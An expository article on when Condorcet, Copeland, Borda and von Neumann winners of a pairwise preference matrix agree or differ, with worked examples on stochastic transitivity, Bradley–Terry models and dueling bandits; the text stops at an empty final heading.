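# When Condorcet, Copeland, Borda and von Neumann winners agree and when they differ

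## The four winners and how each is computed

A pairwise comparison records which of two options a judge prefers. Researchers often collect data this way because people can usually say which of two things is better, even when they cannot reliably score either one. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) lists psychology, chess and other sports among the fields that use such data, along with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a language model on people's choices between pairs of answers.

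Pairwise comparisons alone do not settle which option is best overall. An option that beats every other has an obvious claim, but such an option may not exist, and even when it does, another may have a higher average win rate. Social choice theorists, who study how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, have argued over this since the eighteenth century, when the Marquis de Condorcet and the Chevalier de Borda took opposite sides. The Condorcet, Copeland, Borda and von Neumann winners are four answers to the question, and each depends only on the probability that each option beats each other option.

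### The preference matrix

Suppose there are K options, and write p(i,j) for the probability that option i wins when a judge compares it once with option j. These probabilities form the preference matrix. One of the two options has to win, so p(i,j) + p(j,i) = 1, and p(i,i) = 1/2 by convention. Option i beats option j if p(i,j) is above 1/2, ties with it if p(i,j) is exactly 1/2, and loses to it otherwise. An option that beats another in this sense can still lose a particular comparison. For judges who may also declare a draw, *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) describes a simple convention of giving each option half a point, which in expectation is the same as tossing a coin for the winner.

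The probabilities can come from one judge whose preferences vary or from many judges who disagree. *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (2021) gives an example with three options and 900 voters in three equal groups. The first group ranks the options 1, 2, 3, the second 1, 3, 2, and the third 2, 3, 1. Each voter's ranking is fixed, but a randomly chosen voter has a 2/3 probability of preferring 1 to 2, and the same probability of preferring 1 to 3 and 2 to 3.

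In machine learning, the usual setting is the dueling bandit, which Yisong Yue and colleagues introduced in 2009. A learner repeatedly picks two of the K options, called arms, and sees only which one won that round. It has to estimate the matrix from these results and find the best option, or at least avoid picking bad ones too often while it searches. The definitions below assume the matrix is known, so more data would not resolve a difference between two of the winners.

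Two rescaled versions of p(i,j) shorten the algebra. The gap is p(i,j) − 1/2. The margin, m(i,j), is twice the gap, or p(i,j) − p(j,i), so a 60–40 advantage is a margin of 0.2. *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits* (Saad, Thuot and Verzelen, 2026) uses gaps, while *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) uses margins and calls the table of them the "preference matrix". Both scales give the same winners.

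The matrix below compares three options. Each entry is the probability that the row option beats the column option, except in the last two columns, which hold scores defined in the next paragraphs.

| | against A | against B | against C | options beaten | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 2 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

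### The Condorcet, Copeland and Borda winners

A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option, so every entry in its row exceeds 1/2, leaving out the diagonal. A is a Condorcet winner because the entries in its row are 0.6 and 0.7. There can be at most one Condorcet winner, since two would each have to beat the other.

There may also be no Condorcet winner. Suppose a third of voters rank the options A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3, so the population's preferences form a cycle even though each voter's ranking is consistent.

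A Copeland winner is an option that beats the largest number of other options, however narrowly. Counting the entries above 1/2 in each row gives 2 wins for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. Some option always has the highest count, so a Copeland winner always exists, but several options may tie. In the voters' cycle, all three tie with one win each.

The Borda winner is the option with the highest probability of beating an opponent drawn uniformly from the other options. That probability is (0.6 + 0.7)/2 = 0.65 for A, (0.4 + 0.8)/2 = 0.60 for B, and (0.3 + 0.2)/2 = 0.25 for C. A wins again, but although it beats both rivals, its lead over B is small because B beats C heavily. The Borda score depends on the size of that win, whereas the Copeland count counts only the win itself.

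Some authors, including Busa-Fekete and colleagues and Dudík and colleagues, average the Borda score over all K options, counting each option's comparison with itself as 1/2. This multiplies every score's distance from 1/2 by (K − 1)/K and doesn't change the order of the options.

### The von Neumann winner

The von Neumann winner gives up the demand for a single option. It is a probability distribution w over the options with the following property: draw an option from w, compare it with any fixed option j, and the drawn option wins with probability at least 1/2. In terms of margins,

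w(1)m(1,j) + w(2)m(2,j) + … + w(K)m(K,j) ≥ 0 for every option j.

The support of w is the set of options to which w gives positive probability. If w beats or ties every fixed option, it also beats or ties every distribution over options, because its result against a distribution is an average of its results against the options in it.

Germain Kreweras first considered such distributions in 1965. Peter Fishburn proposed them independently in 1984 and studied them in more detail, according to *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015). Social choice theorists call them maximal lotteries, and economists, mathematicians, political scientists and computer scientists have each rediscovered them since. The name "von Neumann winner" comes from Dudík and colleagues, who were studying dueling bandits and wanted a target for the learner that exists even when there is no Condorcet winner. Their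 learner chooses among policies, which are rules that pick an option after seeing some context, but the condition is otherwise the same as for a maximal lottery.

Dudík and colleagues compute the von Neumann winner from the margins themselves, but older definitions can differ. Kreweras replaced each margin with its sign before computing the lottery, so a 51–49 win counted as much as a 99–1 win. Fishburn allowed any odd function of the margins, which covers both the signs and the margins themselves.

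The name refers to John von Neumann's theory of zero-sum games. Here, two players, Row and Column, each secretly choose an option. A judge compares the two options, and the player whose option loses pays the other one unit. If Row chooses i and Column chooses j, Row's expected gain is the margin m(i,j). Either player may also randomise. If Row draws from distribution w and Column from u, Row's expected gain is G(w,u), the sum of w(i)m(i,j)u(j) over all pairs (i,j). The game is symmetric because both players have the same choices and swapping their distributions reverses the sign of the gain, so G(w,u) = −G(u,w).

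The game's symmetry makes its value zero. Setting u = w in the last equation gives G(w,w) = −G(w,w), so G(w,w) = 0, which means that a player who copies the opponent's distribution breaks even. Column can hold Row to zero by copying whatever distribution Row picks, so Row cannot guarantee more than zero. Row can copy too, so Column cannot guarantee to hold Row below zero. By von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, the most that Row can guarantee equals the least to which Column can hold Row, in every game of this kind with finitely many choices. This common number is the value of the game. The first quantity is at most zero and the second is at least zero, so both are zero.

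It follows that every preference matrix has a von Neumann winner. Some distribution w attains Row's guarantee of zero, so its expected margin against every option j is at least zero, as the definition requires. This holds even when preferences form a cycle, because the argument doesn't assume consistency. In the voters' cycle, the winner is the equal mixture of A, B and C. Against A, for instance, it ties when it draws A, loses with probability 2/3 when it draws B and wins with probability 2/3 when it draws C. Counting the tie as 1/2, its average win probability is exactly 1/2. Some papers, such as *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* (2026), use win probabilities instead of margins as payoffs, which makes the value 1/2 but leaves the optimal distributions unchanged.

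A linear program finds one. The unknowns are the K probabilities w(1), …, w(K) and a number v, and the program maximises v subject to these constraints:

- for every option j, w(1)m(1,j) + … + w(K)m(K,j) ≥ v;
- the probabilities are non-negative and add up to 1.

The number v is the expected margin that w secures against its worst opponent, and its maximum is the value of the game, zero. Everything here is linear in the unknowns, so a standard solver finishes in time polynomial in the size of the matrix, as *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) points out. Because the maximum is known in advance, one can also set v = 0 and look for any w that meets the constraints. For the three-option matrix they read:

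- against A: −0.2 w(B) − 0.4 w(C) ≥ 0
- against B: 0.2 w(A) − 0.6 w(C) ≥ 0
- against C: 0.4 w(A) + 0.6 w(B) ≥ 0

The line for A holds only if B and C both have zero probability, so w(A) = 1, which also satisfies the other two lines. The von Neumann winner is therefore A with certainty, and A is the winner under all four definitions for this matrix.

### What holds for every matrix

Part of that agreement was guaranteed, because a Condorcet winner is always the only Copeland winner. It beats all K − 1 other options, while every other option loses to it and so beats at most K − 2.

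It is also the only von Neumann winner. The distribution that puts all its probability on c satisfies the definition, since c beats every other option and ties with itself. Any distribution that gives some probability to another option fails the definition because it loses to c: a draw of c ties and a draw of anything else has a negative margin, so the average is negative. The line for A in the linear program was a numerical example of this argument.

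Every entry in c's row except the diagonal exceeds 1/2, so the Condorcet winner's Borda score, which is the average of those entries, is always above 1/2. Another option may have a higher Borda score, in which case c is not the Borda winner.

However, the Borda winner can never be an option that loses to every other option. For each pair of options, the margins m(i,j) and m(j,i) cancel, so the whole matrix of margins sums to zero. In the example, the row sums are 0.6, 0.4 and −1.0. An option's Borda score is 1/2 plus its row sum divided by 2(K − 1), so the K Borda scores average exactly 1/2 and the highest is at least 1/2. An option that loses to every other option has only negative margins, so its score is below 1/2.

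An option that loses to every other option cannot be a Copeland winner either, since it has no wins and each of its opponents has at least one. It also cannot be in the support of a von Neumann winner w, because w ties exactly with each option in its support, a fact that also helps with later calculations. When w plays against itself, the expected margin is zero. This margin is a weighted average of w's margins against the options in its support, none of which is negative, so each must be zero. But w would beat an option that loses to all the others, unless w consisted of that option alone, in which case w would lose to everything else, which a von Neumann winner cannot do.

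### What ties do

The uniqueness results above need the Condorcet winner to beat its rivals outright. Suppose instead that option i ties with both j and k, while j beats k with probability 0.6. Options i and j are both unbeaten, so each is what *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* calls a weak Condorcet winner.

Under the definition above, which counts only the options beaten, the Copeland winner is j, with one win to i's none. This result depends on how ties are scored. Dudík and colleagues list three sensible Copeland scores: the number of options beaten, the number beaten or tied, and wins minus losses. Option j leads i by 1 to 0 on the first and third scores, but they are level on the second, which counts a tie as much as a win. The three scores can rank options differently only when there are ties.

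The von Neumann winner is no longer unique. It can't include k, because any distribution that gives k positive probability has a negative margin against j. Any split of the probability between i and j satisfies the definition, including putting all of it on one of them. The smallest case is two tied options, where every distribution over them is a von Neumann winner.

There can be several von Neumann winners even when no two options tie. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.6, and a fourth option D loses to A and to B with probability 0.6 each but beats C with probability 0.7. The equal mixture of A, B and C and the mixture with probability 1/2 on A and 1/4 each on C and D both tie with all four options, so both are von Neumann winners. This happens only because D's margin over C, 0.4, exactly equals the sum of its margins of defeat against A and B. A slight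 change in that margin leaves a single winner. Matrices with several von Neumann winners are exceptional in this sense, and *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* treats them as negligible. They cannot occur when an odd number of voters each give a strict ranking.

### Weak, moderate and strong stochastic transitivity

Most of the remaining differences between the winners depend on how consistent the matrix is. Three standard conditions measure this. Each applies when i beats or ties j and j beats or ties k, but they differ in what they require of i against k.

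- Weak stochastic transitivity: i beats or ties k.
- Moderate stochastic transitivity: p(i,k) is at least the smaller of p(i,j) and p(j,k).
- Strong stochastic transitivity: p(i,k) is at least the larger of p(i,j) and p(j,k).

Strong transitivity implies moderate, and moderate implies weak. Some authors define moderate transitivity slightly more strictly. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026), for example, requires p(i,k) to exceed the smaller of the other two probabilities unless all three are equal.

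Varying p(A,C) in the example matrix while keeping p(A,B) = 0.6 and p(B,C) = 0.8 shows how the transitivity conditions differ. The matrix is strongly transitive when p(A,C) is at least 0.8. From 0.6 up to 0.8, a range that includes the table's value of 0.7, it is only moderately transitive. Between 0.5 and 0.6, only weak transitivity holds. Below 0.5, the options form a cycle. Weak transitivity also fails at exactly 0.5, because C ties with A and A beats B, so C would have to beat or tie B, but C loses to B. Toyoda points out the same boundary case.

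Weak transitivity amounts to a total order of the options, up to ties, because at least one of any two options beats or ties the other, and this relation is transitive. If a single option ranks first, it is the Condorcet winner. If several share first place, they tie with one another and beat all the others, so each is a Copeland winner, and the von Neumann winners are exactly the distributions over them. The case with i, j and k cannot arise, because k ties with i and i ties with j, so by transitivity k would have to beat or tie j.

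Whether real comparisons satisfy the condition is an empirical question, and the usual tests can't confirm that they do. These tests take transitivity as the hypothesis to reject, so a data set may pass only because it is too small to reveal a violation. Toyoda instead takes the failure of weak transitivity as the hypothesis to reject. The test measures the evidence for transitivity in every set of three options and uses the weakest result. With many comparisons per pair, the threshold at the 5 per cent level is about 4.23, however many options there are.

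Strong transitivity also makes it possible to estimate the whole preference matrix from data. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) proves this, and also that the moderate and weak conditions are too loose for any meaningful estimate. Weak transitivity is enough to make the Condorcet, Copeland and von Neumann winners the same whenever one option ranks alone at the top. The Borda winner can still differ from them under weak transitivity, but under strong transitivity it is the same option.

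## Bradley–Terry and strongly transitive preferences, where all four agree

The simplest strongly transitive preferences come from giving each option a score and letting only the difference between two scores decide how often one option beats the other. In the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, option i has a score r(i), and

p(i,j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(i) − r(j)))).

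The right-hand side is the logistic function of r(i) − r(j). It equals 1/2 when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as i's lead grows. Writing s(i) = e^(r(i)) for the strength of option i gives p(i,j) = s(i)/(s(i) + s(j)), which is easier to work out by hand. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) points out that the Bradley–Terry model underlies most reward models, the networks that developers train to score a language model's answers.

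### A worked example

Four options A, B, C and D have strengths 9, 6, 4 and 1. A beats B with probability 9/(9 + 6) = 0.6, and the other pairwise probabilities follow from the same formula.

| | score r | against A | against B | against C | against D | options beaten | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.20 | 0.5 | 0.600 | 0.692 | 0.900 | 3 | 0.731 |
| B | 1.79 | 0.400 | 0.5 | 0.600 | 0.857 | 2 | 0.619 |
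| C | 1.39 | 0.308 | 0.400 | 0.5 | 0.800 | 1 | 0.503 |
| D | 0 | 0.100 | 0.143 | 0.200 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.148 |

A has the highest score and beats every other option, so it is the Condorcet winner and therefore also the only Copeland and von Neumann winner.

A is also the Borda winner, because the entries in every column of the table fall from top to bottom. Against D, for instance, A wins with probability 0.9, B with 0.857 and C with 0.8. A higher-scored option has a better chance against every opponent, and therefore a better average. In any Bradley–Terry matrix, the Borda scores thus rank all the options in the order of r.

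Under Bradley–Terry, p(A,B) and p(B,C) also determine p(A,C) exactly, because the odds multiply. The odds of A over B are 9 to 6, or 1.5, and the odds of B over C are also 1.5, so the odds of A over C are 9 to 4, or 2.25. This makes p(A,C) about 0.692, whereas strong transitivity requires only that it be at least 0.6.

### Any common link function will do

The logistic function is not essential. Suppose that p(i,j) = F(r(i) − r(j)), where F is strictly increasing and F(t) + F(−t) = 1, so that the probabilities for i and j add up to 1. Statisticians call F the link function. Setting t = 0 gives F(0) = 1/2. Every such model is strongly transitive, and the proof takes three steps:

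- Suppose i beats or ties j. Then F(r(i) − r(j)) is at least F(0), and since F is strictly increasing, r(i) − r(j) is at least zero.
- Suppose also that j beats or ties k. By the same argument, r(j) − r(k) is at least zero.
- The difference r(i) − r(k) is the sum of these two non-negative numbers, so it is at least as large as either. Applying F to all three differences shows that p(i,k) is at least as large as both p(i,j) and p(j,k).

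Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) prove the same result in *Carrot and Stick* and list models it covers. If F is the cumulative normal distribution, the model is Thurstone's, which is older than Bradley–Terry. More generally, if a judge adds independent noise from one common distribution to each option's score and chooses the larger total, F is the cumulative distribution of the difference between two noise terms. Chawla and colleagues use another variant, in which the judge picks at random with probability α and otherwise follows Bradley–Terry. The win probability is then α/2 plus (1 − α) times the logistic function of the score difference, so it still increases with that difference if α is below 1.

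The proof needs F to be strictly increasing. Suppose a judge can't tell options apart when their scores differ by 1 or less, so F is flat at 1/2 over that range. If i, j and k have scores 0, 1 and −0.5, then i ties with j and j beats k, but i only ties with k, so strong transitivity fails. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* allows flat stretches in F and avoids this problem by defining strong transitivity as the existence of an order in which each option does at least as well against every opponent as the options below it. The two definitions differ only when there are ties.

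The converse is false, because some strongly transitive matrices do not fit any common link. The same paper has an example with four cars. Car 1 beats car 2 with probability 6/8 and car 3 beats car 4 with probability 5/8, so under a common link r(1) − r(2) would exceed r(3) − r(4). Adding r(2) − r(3) to both sides shows r(1) − r(3) would exceed r(2) − r(4), so car 1 would beat car 3 at least as often as car 2 beats car 4. But car 1 beats car 3 with probability 7/8, while car 2 beats car 4 with probability 1. A buyer could produce these probabilities by always choosing the more economical car when the difference in fuel economy is large and otherwise judging by comfort. If car 1 always beats car 4, and car 2 beats car 3 with probability 6/8, the matrix is strongly transitive and car 1 wins under all four definitions.

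### Why strong transitivity makes the Condorcet winner the Borda winner

Strong transitivity is enough for agreement even without scores. Akash, Gajane and Singh (2026), in *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits*, prove this by comparing the Condorcet winner c with any other option i, one opponent at a time. The difference between their Borda scores is

[p(c,i) − p(i,c) + the sum of p(c,j) − p(i,j) over all other options j] / (K − 1).

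Consider an opponent j other than c and i.

- If i beats or ties j, then c beats i and i beats or ties j, so strong transitivity gives p(c,j) ≥ p(i,j).
- If i loses to j, then p(i,j) is below 1/2. The Condorcet winner beats j, so p(c,j) is above 1/2.

No term in the sum is negative. The remaining term, p(c,i) − p(i,c), is the margin of c over i, m(c,i), which is positive because c beats i. So c has a higher Borda score than every other option i, with a lead of at least m(c,i)/(K − 1). In the Bradley–Terry table, A's lead over B must be at least 0.2/3, or 0.067, and it is actually 0.112.

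If several options tie for first place, there is no Condorcet winner, but the Borda score still agrees with the Copeland and von Neumann definitions. Suppose i and j tie at the top and both beat k. Strong transitivity applied to i, j, k gives p(i,k) ≥ p(j,k), and applied to j, i, k it gives p(j,k) ≥ p(i,k), so p(i,k) = p(j,k). The tied options therefore have identical rows and equal Borda scores.

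The size of the Borda lead matters when someone has to estimate it from data. *Replicable Dueling Bandits* (2026) bounds it under one further assumption, a triangle inequality for gaps: when i ranks above j and j above k, the gap between i and k is at most the sum of the gaps between i and j and between j and k. Let g be the top option's gap over option i. Each opponent then adds between 0 and 2g to the top option's advantage over i, and each opponent ranked at or above i adds at least g. If scores include self-comparisons and i ranks third among 30 options, the guaranteed lead is only 3/30 of g. Many weak options can make the Borda lead much smaller than the direct gap, because the top option and i beat them almost equally often.

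### Row dominance

The proof used strong transitivity only to establish row dominance, which means that the top option c does at least as well as every other option i against each opponent j, or p(c,j) ≥ p(i,j). Under row dominance, the lower options need not rank consistently among themselves. Strong transitivity is stronger because it orders all the rows. If we remove the top option from a strongly transitive matrix, the next option's row dominates those that remain, and so on down the list.

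Row dominance also implies that c never loses, because taking c itself as the opponent gives 1/2 ≥ p(i,c) for every i. If c beats all the others outright, it is the only winner under each of the four definitions.

Row dominance has an exact meaning in terms of Borda scores. So far the opponent has come uniformly from the other options. Suppose instead that it comes from any opponent distribution q over all K options, and define the Borda score of i under q as

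q(1)p(i,1) + q(2)p(i,2) + … + q(K)p(i,K),

counting i's comparison with itself as 1/2. Then c has the highest score, possibly tied, under every opponent distribution if and only if c's row dominates.

If c does at least as well as i against each opponent, it does at least as well on any weighted average of them. Conversely, suppose c has the highest score for every q. When q always draws opponent j, each option's score is its probability of beating j, so p(c,j) ≥ p(i,j) for every i. This holds for every j, which gives row dominance.

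This result depends on including self-comparisons, although leaving them out does not change the ranking when q is uniform. In the Bradley–Terry table, suppose that 90 per cent of opponents are B and 10 per cent are D. A scores 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.63. Without self-comparisons, B is compared only with D and scores 0.857. This is higher than A's score, even though A does better against every opponent, because only A's score includes comparisons with B, the stronger opponent. Counting B's comparisons with itself as 1/2 lowers its score to 0.536.

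Row dominance can hold even when the options below the winner form a preference cycle. In the next matrix, B beats C, C beats D and D beats B, so even weak transitivity fails.

| | against A | against B | against C | against D | options beaten | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 3 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.4 |
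| D | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 |

A has the largest entry in every column and wins under all four definitions. Transitivity is therefore sufficient for agreement but not necessary.

Row dominance isn't necessary either, as long as the Borda score uses uniform opponents. In the three-option matrix of the previous section, A won under all four definitions even though it beats C less often than B does (with probability 0.7 rather than 0.8). A does better than B by 0.1 when the opponent is A or B and worse by 0.1 when the opponent is C, so B has the higher Borda score when more than half of the opponents are C.

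### How strong transitivity can fail

Under a single common link, every comparison is equally noisy, but some pairs may be harder to compare than others. Choosing between two laptops that differ only in colour is easier than choosing between two that differ in speed, storage and operating system. *Is Complexity the Problem?* describes models in which the win probability is F((r(i) − r(j))/d(i,j)), where d(i,j) measures how difficult the comparison is.

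If the difficulties obey the triangle inequality, d(i,k) ≤ d(i,j) + d(j,k), the preferences are moderately transitive. If x and y are the score differences between i and j and between j and k, and a and b are the corresponding difficulties, then the ratio of score difference to difficulty for i against k is at least (x + y)/(a + b). This lies between x/a and y/b, so the ratio for i against k is at least the smaller of the two.

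When pairs differ in difficulty, p(A,C) can be smaller than the larger of p(A,B) and p(B,C). For example, let A, B and C have scores 3, 2 and 0, with difficulty 1 for the pairs A–B and B–C and difficulty 2 for A–C. If each win probability is the logistic function of the score difference divided by the difficulty, A beats B with probability 0.731, B beats C with probability 0.881 and A beats C with probability 0.818. Strong transitivity fails, and A's row does not dominate B's, because B does better against C. If the difficulty of A–C rises to 6, which breaks the triangle inequality, p(A,C) falls to 0.622 and only weak transitivity holds.

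Strong transitivity can also fail because judges disagree. Even if each judge follows Bradley–Terry exactly, the probabilities for a randomly chosen judge are averages, and the average of several Bradley–Terry matrices is generally not a Bradley–Terry matrix. Suppose half the judges give A, B and C the strengths 9, 3 and 1, while the other half are indifferent. The average probabilities are 0.625 for A over B, 0.625 for B over C and 0.7 for A over C. Under Bradley–Terry, the first two probabilities would imply 0.735 for A over C.

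That mixture is still strongly transitive, but others are not. If each of the three groups in the previous section's voters' cycle has widely spaced Bradley–Terry scores, each judge almost always follows their group's ranking. The average matrix is then a cycle with probabilities close to 2/3.

Disagreement among judges can produce only some combinations of preference probabilities. Any ranking of A, B and C makes either one or two of the statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A" true, so the sum p(A,B) + p(B,C) + p(C,A) must lie between 1 and 2 for a mixture of rankings. *Is Complexity the Problem?* shows that the same limits hold for a mixture of strongly transitive judges. If the probabilities are 0.9 for A over B, 0.9 for B over C and only 0.6 for A over C, the sum is 2.2. Disagreement alone cannot explain these probabilities, but difficulty in comparing A with C can.

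### How often it fails in practice

Yisong Yue and Thorsten Joachims observed in 2011 that real comparisons often violate strong transitivity, and they replaced it with a looser condition for their dueling-bandit algorithm. The condition applies only to triples containing the best option and two others, j and k, with j preferred to k. It requires γ times the best option's gap over k to be at least as large as both the best option's gap over j and j's gap over k. Strong transitivity corresponds to γ = 1.

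*Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem* (Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues, 2013) measured γ for search rankers, functions that order documents by relevance to a query. It used 64 simple rankers and estimated each win probability from 4,000 comparisons with simulated clicks. γ had to exceed 1 in every problem tested: it was 4.85 with 16 rankers, 11.6 with 32 and 47.3 with all 64. (The appendix states the condition in probabilities, but γ would then never need to exceed 2, so these values must refer to gaps.) One near-tie between the best ranker and another is enough to make γ very large, so these figures do not measure how common violations are.

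As Zoghi and colleagues drew larger subsets of rankers from the same data, the chance that a subset had a complete order without cycles fell rapidly. However, more than 97 per cent of subsets at every size had a Condorcet winner.

*Is Complexity the Problem?* reanalysed two experiments on human choices from 2018. In one, 31 people chose between every pair of 17 snacks. In the other, people judged which of two distorted images looked more like an original, with 40 answers for each pair. The table gives the share of triples that violate each condition. The last column gives the share that no mixture of strongly transitive people could produce.

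| | triples | strong | moderate | weak | mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| snacks | 680 | 41.8% | 10.7% | 4.0% | 0% |
| images | 22,400 | 29.8% | 3.4% | 0.9% | 0.1% |

These raw counts overstate the true number of violations. With 31 answers per pair, the standard error of a win rate near 1/2 is about 9 percentage points, so some triples would fail by chance even if the underlying preferences were strongly transitive. In one of the snack cycles, M&M's beat Fruit Snacks, Fruit Snacks beat Reese's and Reese's beat M&M's, each by only 18 votes to 13.

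Disagreement between people could plausibly explain most of the remaining violations. A mixture of consistent people can reproduce the preferences in every set of five snacks and in all but 0.7 per cent of the sets of five images. Such mixtures can reproduce only 4.8 per cent of randomly generated five-option matrices, so the close fit isn't just a result of their flexibility. The snack experiment also contains direct evidence of opposed tastes. In a separate task with ten repetitions, 9 of the 31 people always preferred Fruit Snacks to a reference chocolate bar and the bar to M&M's, while 6 always had the opposite preferences.

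Language models violate strong transitivity too. Chawla and colleagues asked seven open-weight models to compare 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, whom a runaway car should hit, which city is larger and which isotope has the longer half-life. In nearly all cases, the violations were larger than sampling noise would produce if each item had a single score, under any common link function. They remained significant when the researchers held the prompt wording and option order fixed. In the car dilemmas, for example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

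A mixture of Bradley–Terry models often predicted the choices better than a single model. But in 8 of the 29 combinations of judge and task, the fitted mixture put nearly all its weight on one component, so disagreement among several internal rankings does not explain the violations in those 8 cases.

How well Bradley–Terry fits depends heavily on the subject matter. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) fitted a model that allows cycles to results from the video game StarCraft II and professional tennis. For StarCraft, the model predicted 76.6 per cent of held-out results correctly, against 71.3 per cent for Bradley–Terry, and its estimates violated transitivity in 70 per cent of player triples. Three probabilities drawn uniformly at random would violate strong transitivity 75 per cent of the time. For tennis, Bradley–Terry predicted slightly better than the more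 flexible model.

Older experiments gave more support to strong transitivity. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* cites several from 1959 to 1997, and quotes the last one's conclusion that common-link models failed but strong transitivity "usually survives scrutiny". Singh and Davidov (2026) argue in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* that researchers rarely check the common-link assumption, and that violations are common and can substantially change a ranking.

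But a violation of strong transitivity need not change the winner. Suppose i beats both j and k, and j beats k. For i's row to dominate, p(i,k) has to be at least p(j,k), but it can be smaller than p(i,j). In the snack data, KitKat beat M&M's with probability 0.839, M&M's beat Fruit Snacks with 0.581, and KitKat beat Fruit Snacks with 0.613. Strong transitivity fails because 0.613 is less than 0.839. But KitKat did better against Fruit Snacks than M&M's did, so it wins this triple under all four definitions.

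## A consistent ranking in which Borda rejects the Condorcet winner

The Borda winner can differ from the Condorcet winner even when the options have a clear order from best to worst. In the next matrix, option 1 narrowly beats options 2 and 3, and option 2 beats option 3 by a wide margin.

| | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 | options beaten | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 2 | 0.510 |
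| 2 | 0.49 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.695 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.295 |

The pairwise preferences follow the order 1, 2, 3 without a cycle, so the matrix is weakly transitive. It is also moderately transitive, because p(1,3) is at least the smaller of p(1,2) and p(2,3), which is 0.51. Raising p(1,3) to 0.52 would satisfy the slightly stricter definition that some authors use and change each Borda score by at most 0.005. Strong transitivity fails because it requires p(1,3) to be at least 0.90.

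Option 1 is the Condorcet winner, so it is also the only Copeland and von Neumann winner. Option 2 wins under Borda by a large margin.

The two methods can disagree because Borda and Condorcet used pairwise votes differently. According to a history published by the Mathematical Association of America, Borda added up the votes each candidate received across all the pairs, while Condorcet used the votes in each pair only to decide who won it.

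### When the two winners differ

Write d(i,j) for the gap of option i over option j. With three options, the Borda scores of options 1 and 2 are

- option 1: 1/2 + [d(1,2) + d(1,3)]/2
- option 2: 1/2 + [d(2,3) − d(1,2)]/2

Subtracting one from the other shows that option 1 outscores option 2 exactly when

2d(1,2) + d(1,3) > d(2,3).

The gap between options 1 and 2 counts twice because it raises option 1's score and lowers option 2's. In the example, the left side is 0.03 and the right side is 0.40. If p(2,3) stayed at 0.90 and option 1 beat both rivals equally often, it would need to beat each more than 63.3 per cent of the time to be the Borda winner.

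With K options, every additional opponent contributes a term. Option i outscores option j exactly when

2d(i,j) + the sum of d(i,k) − d(j,k) over all other options k

is positive. The expression is the previous section's formula for the difference between two Borda scores, multiplied by K − 1 and written in gaps. Jamieson, Katariya and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Dueling Bandits*, found that a few terms often settle the sign. In two collections of web-search data, they could tell that the Borda winner outscored another option by looking only at the few opponents against which the two differed most.

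*Beat the Mean Bandit* (Yue and Joachims, 2011) provides real data on which to try the formula. It used searchers' clicks to compare six ways of ranking results, A to F, in the arXiv preprint archive's search engine. A beat B with a gap of 0.05, which contributes 0.10. A's gaps against C, D, E and F minus B's were 0, −0.02, 0.03 and 0.01, so the total is 0.12. Strong transitivity fails because B did better than A against D, but A is still both the Condorcet and the Borda winner.

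### How large the conflict can become

Jamieson and colleagues describe an extreme case. The Condorcet winner, c, beats every other option with probability 0.51. Option b loses to c with probability 0.51 but beats all the rest every time. With K options, c has a Borda score of 0.51, while b has a score of (0.49 + K − 2)/(K − 1), which approaches 1 as K grows.

| options | Borda score of c | Borda score of b | win probability above which c must be the Borda winner |
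|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.745 | 0.667 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.873 | 0.800 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.943 | 0.900 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.995 | 0.990 |

A Condorcet winner's Borda score is always above 1/2 and no score can exceed 1, so the gap between the Borda winner's score and the Condorcet winner's is always less than 1/2. In this family of matrices, the gap gets arbitrarily close to 1/2 if c's win probability also falls towards 1/2.

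The last column of the table is (K − 1)/K. To derive it, suppose that c beats every rival with probability at least q. Its Borda score is then at least q. A rival's score is at most [(1 − q) + (K − 2)]/(K − 1), which it reaches by beating everything except c with certainty. So c is sure to have the highest score when q is above (K − 1)/K. Baharad and Nitzan (2003), in *The Borda rule, Condorcet consistency and Condorcet stability*, identify the same fraction as the smallest majority that is sure to get its way under the Borda rule if voters report their rankings honestly. With 100 options the fraction is 99 per cent, so a 98 per cent majority isn't always enough.

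The Condorcet winner can also rank low under Borda. Suppose there are ten options and c beats each of the others with probability 0.51. Eight of the others tie with one another and always beat the remaining one. Each of the eight has a Borda score of 0.554, so c, at 0.51, comes ninth. A Condorcet winner can never come last, because its Borda score is always above the average.

### The majority argument

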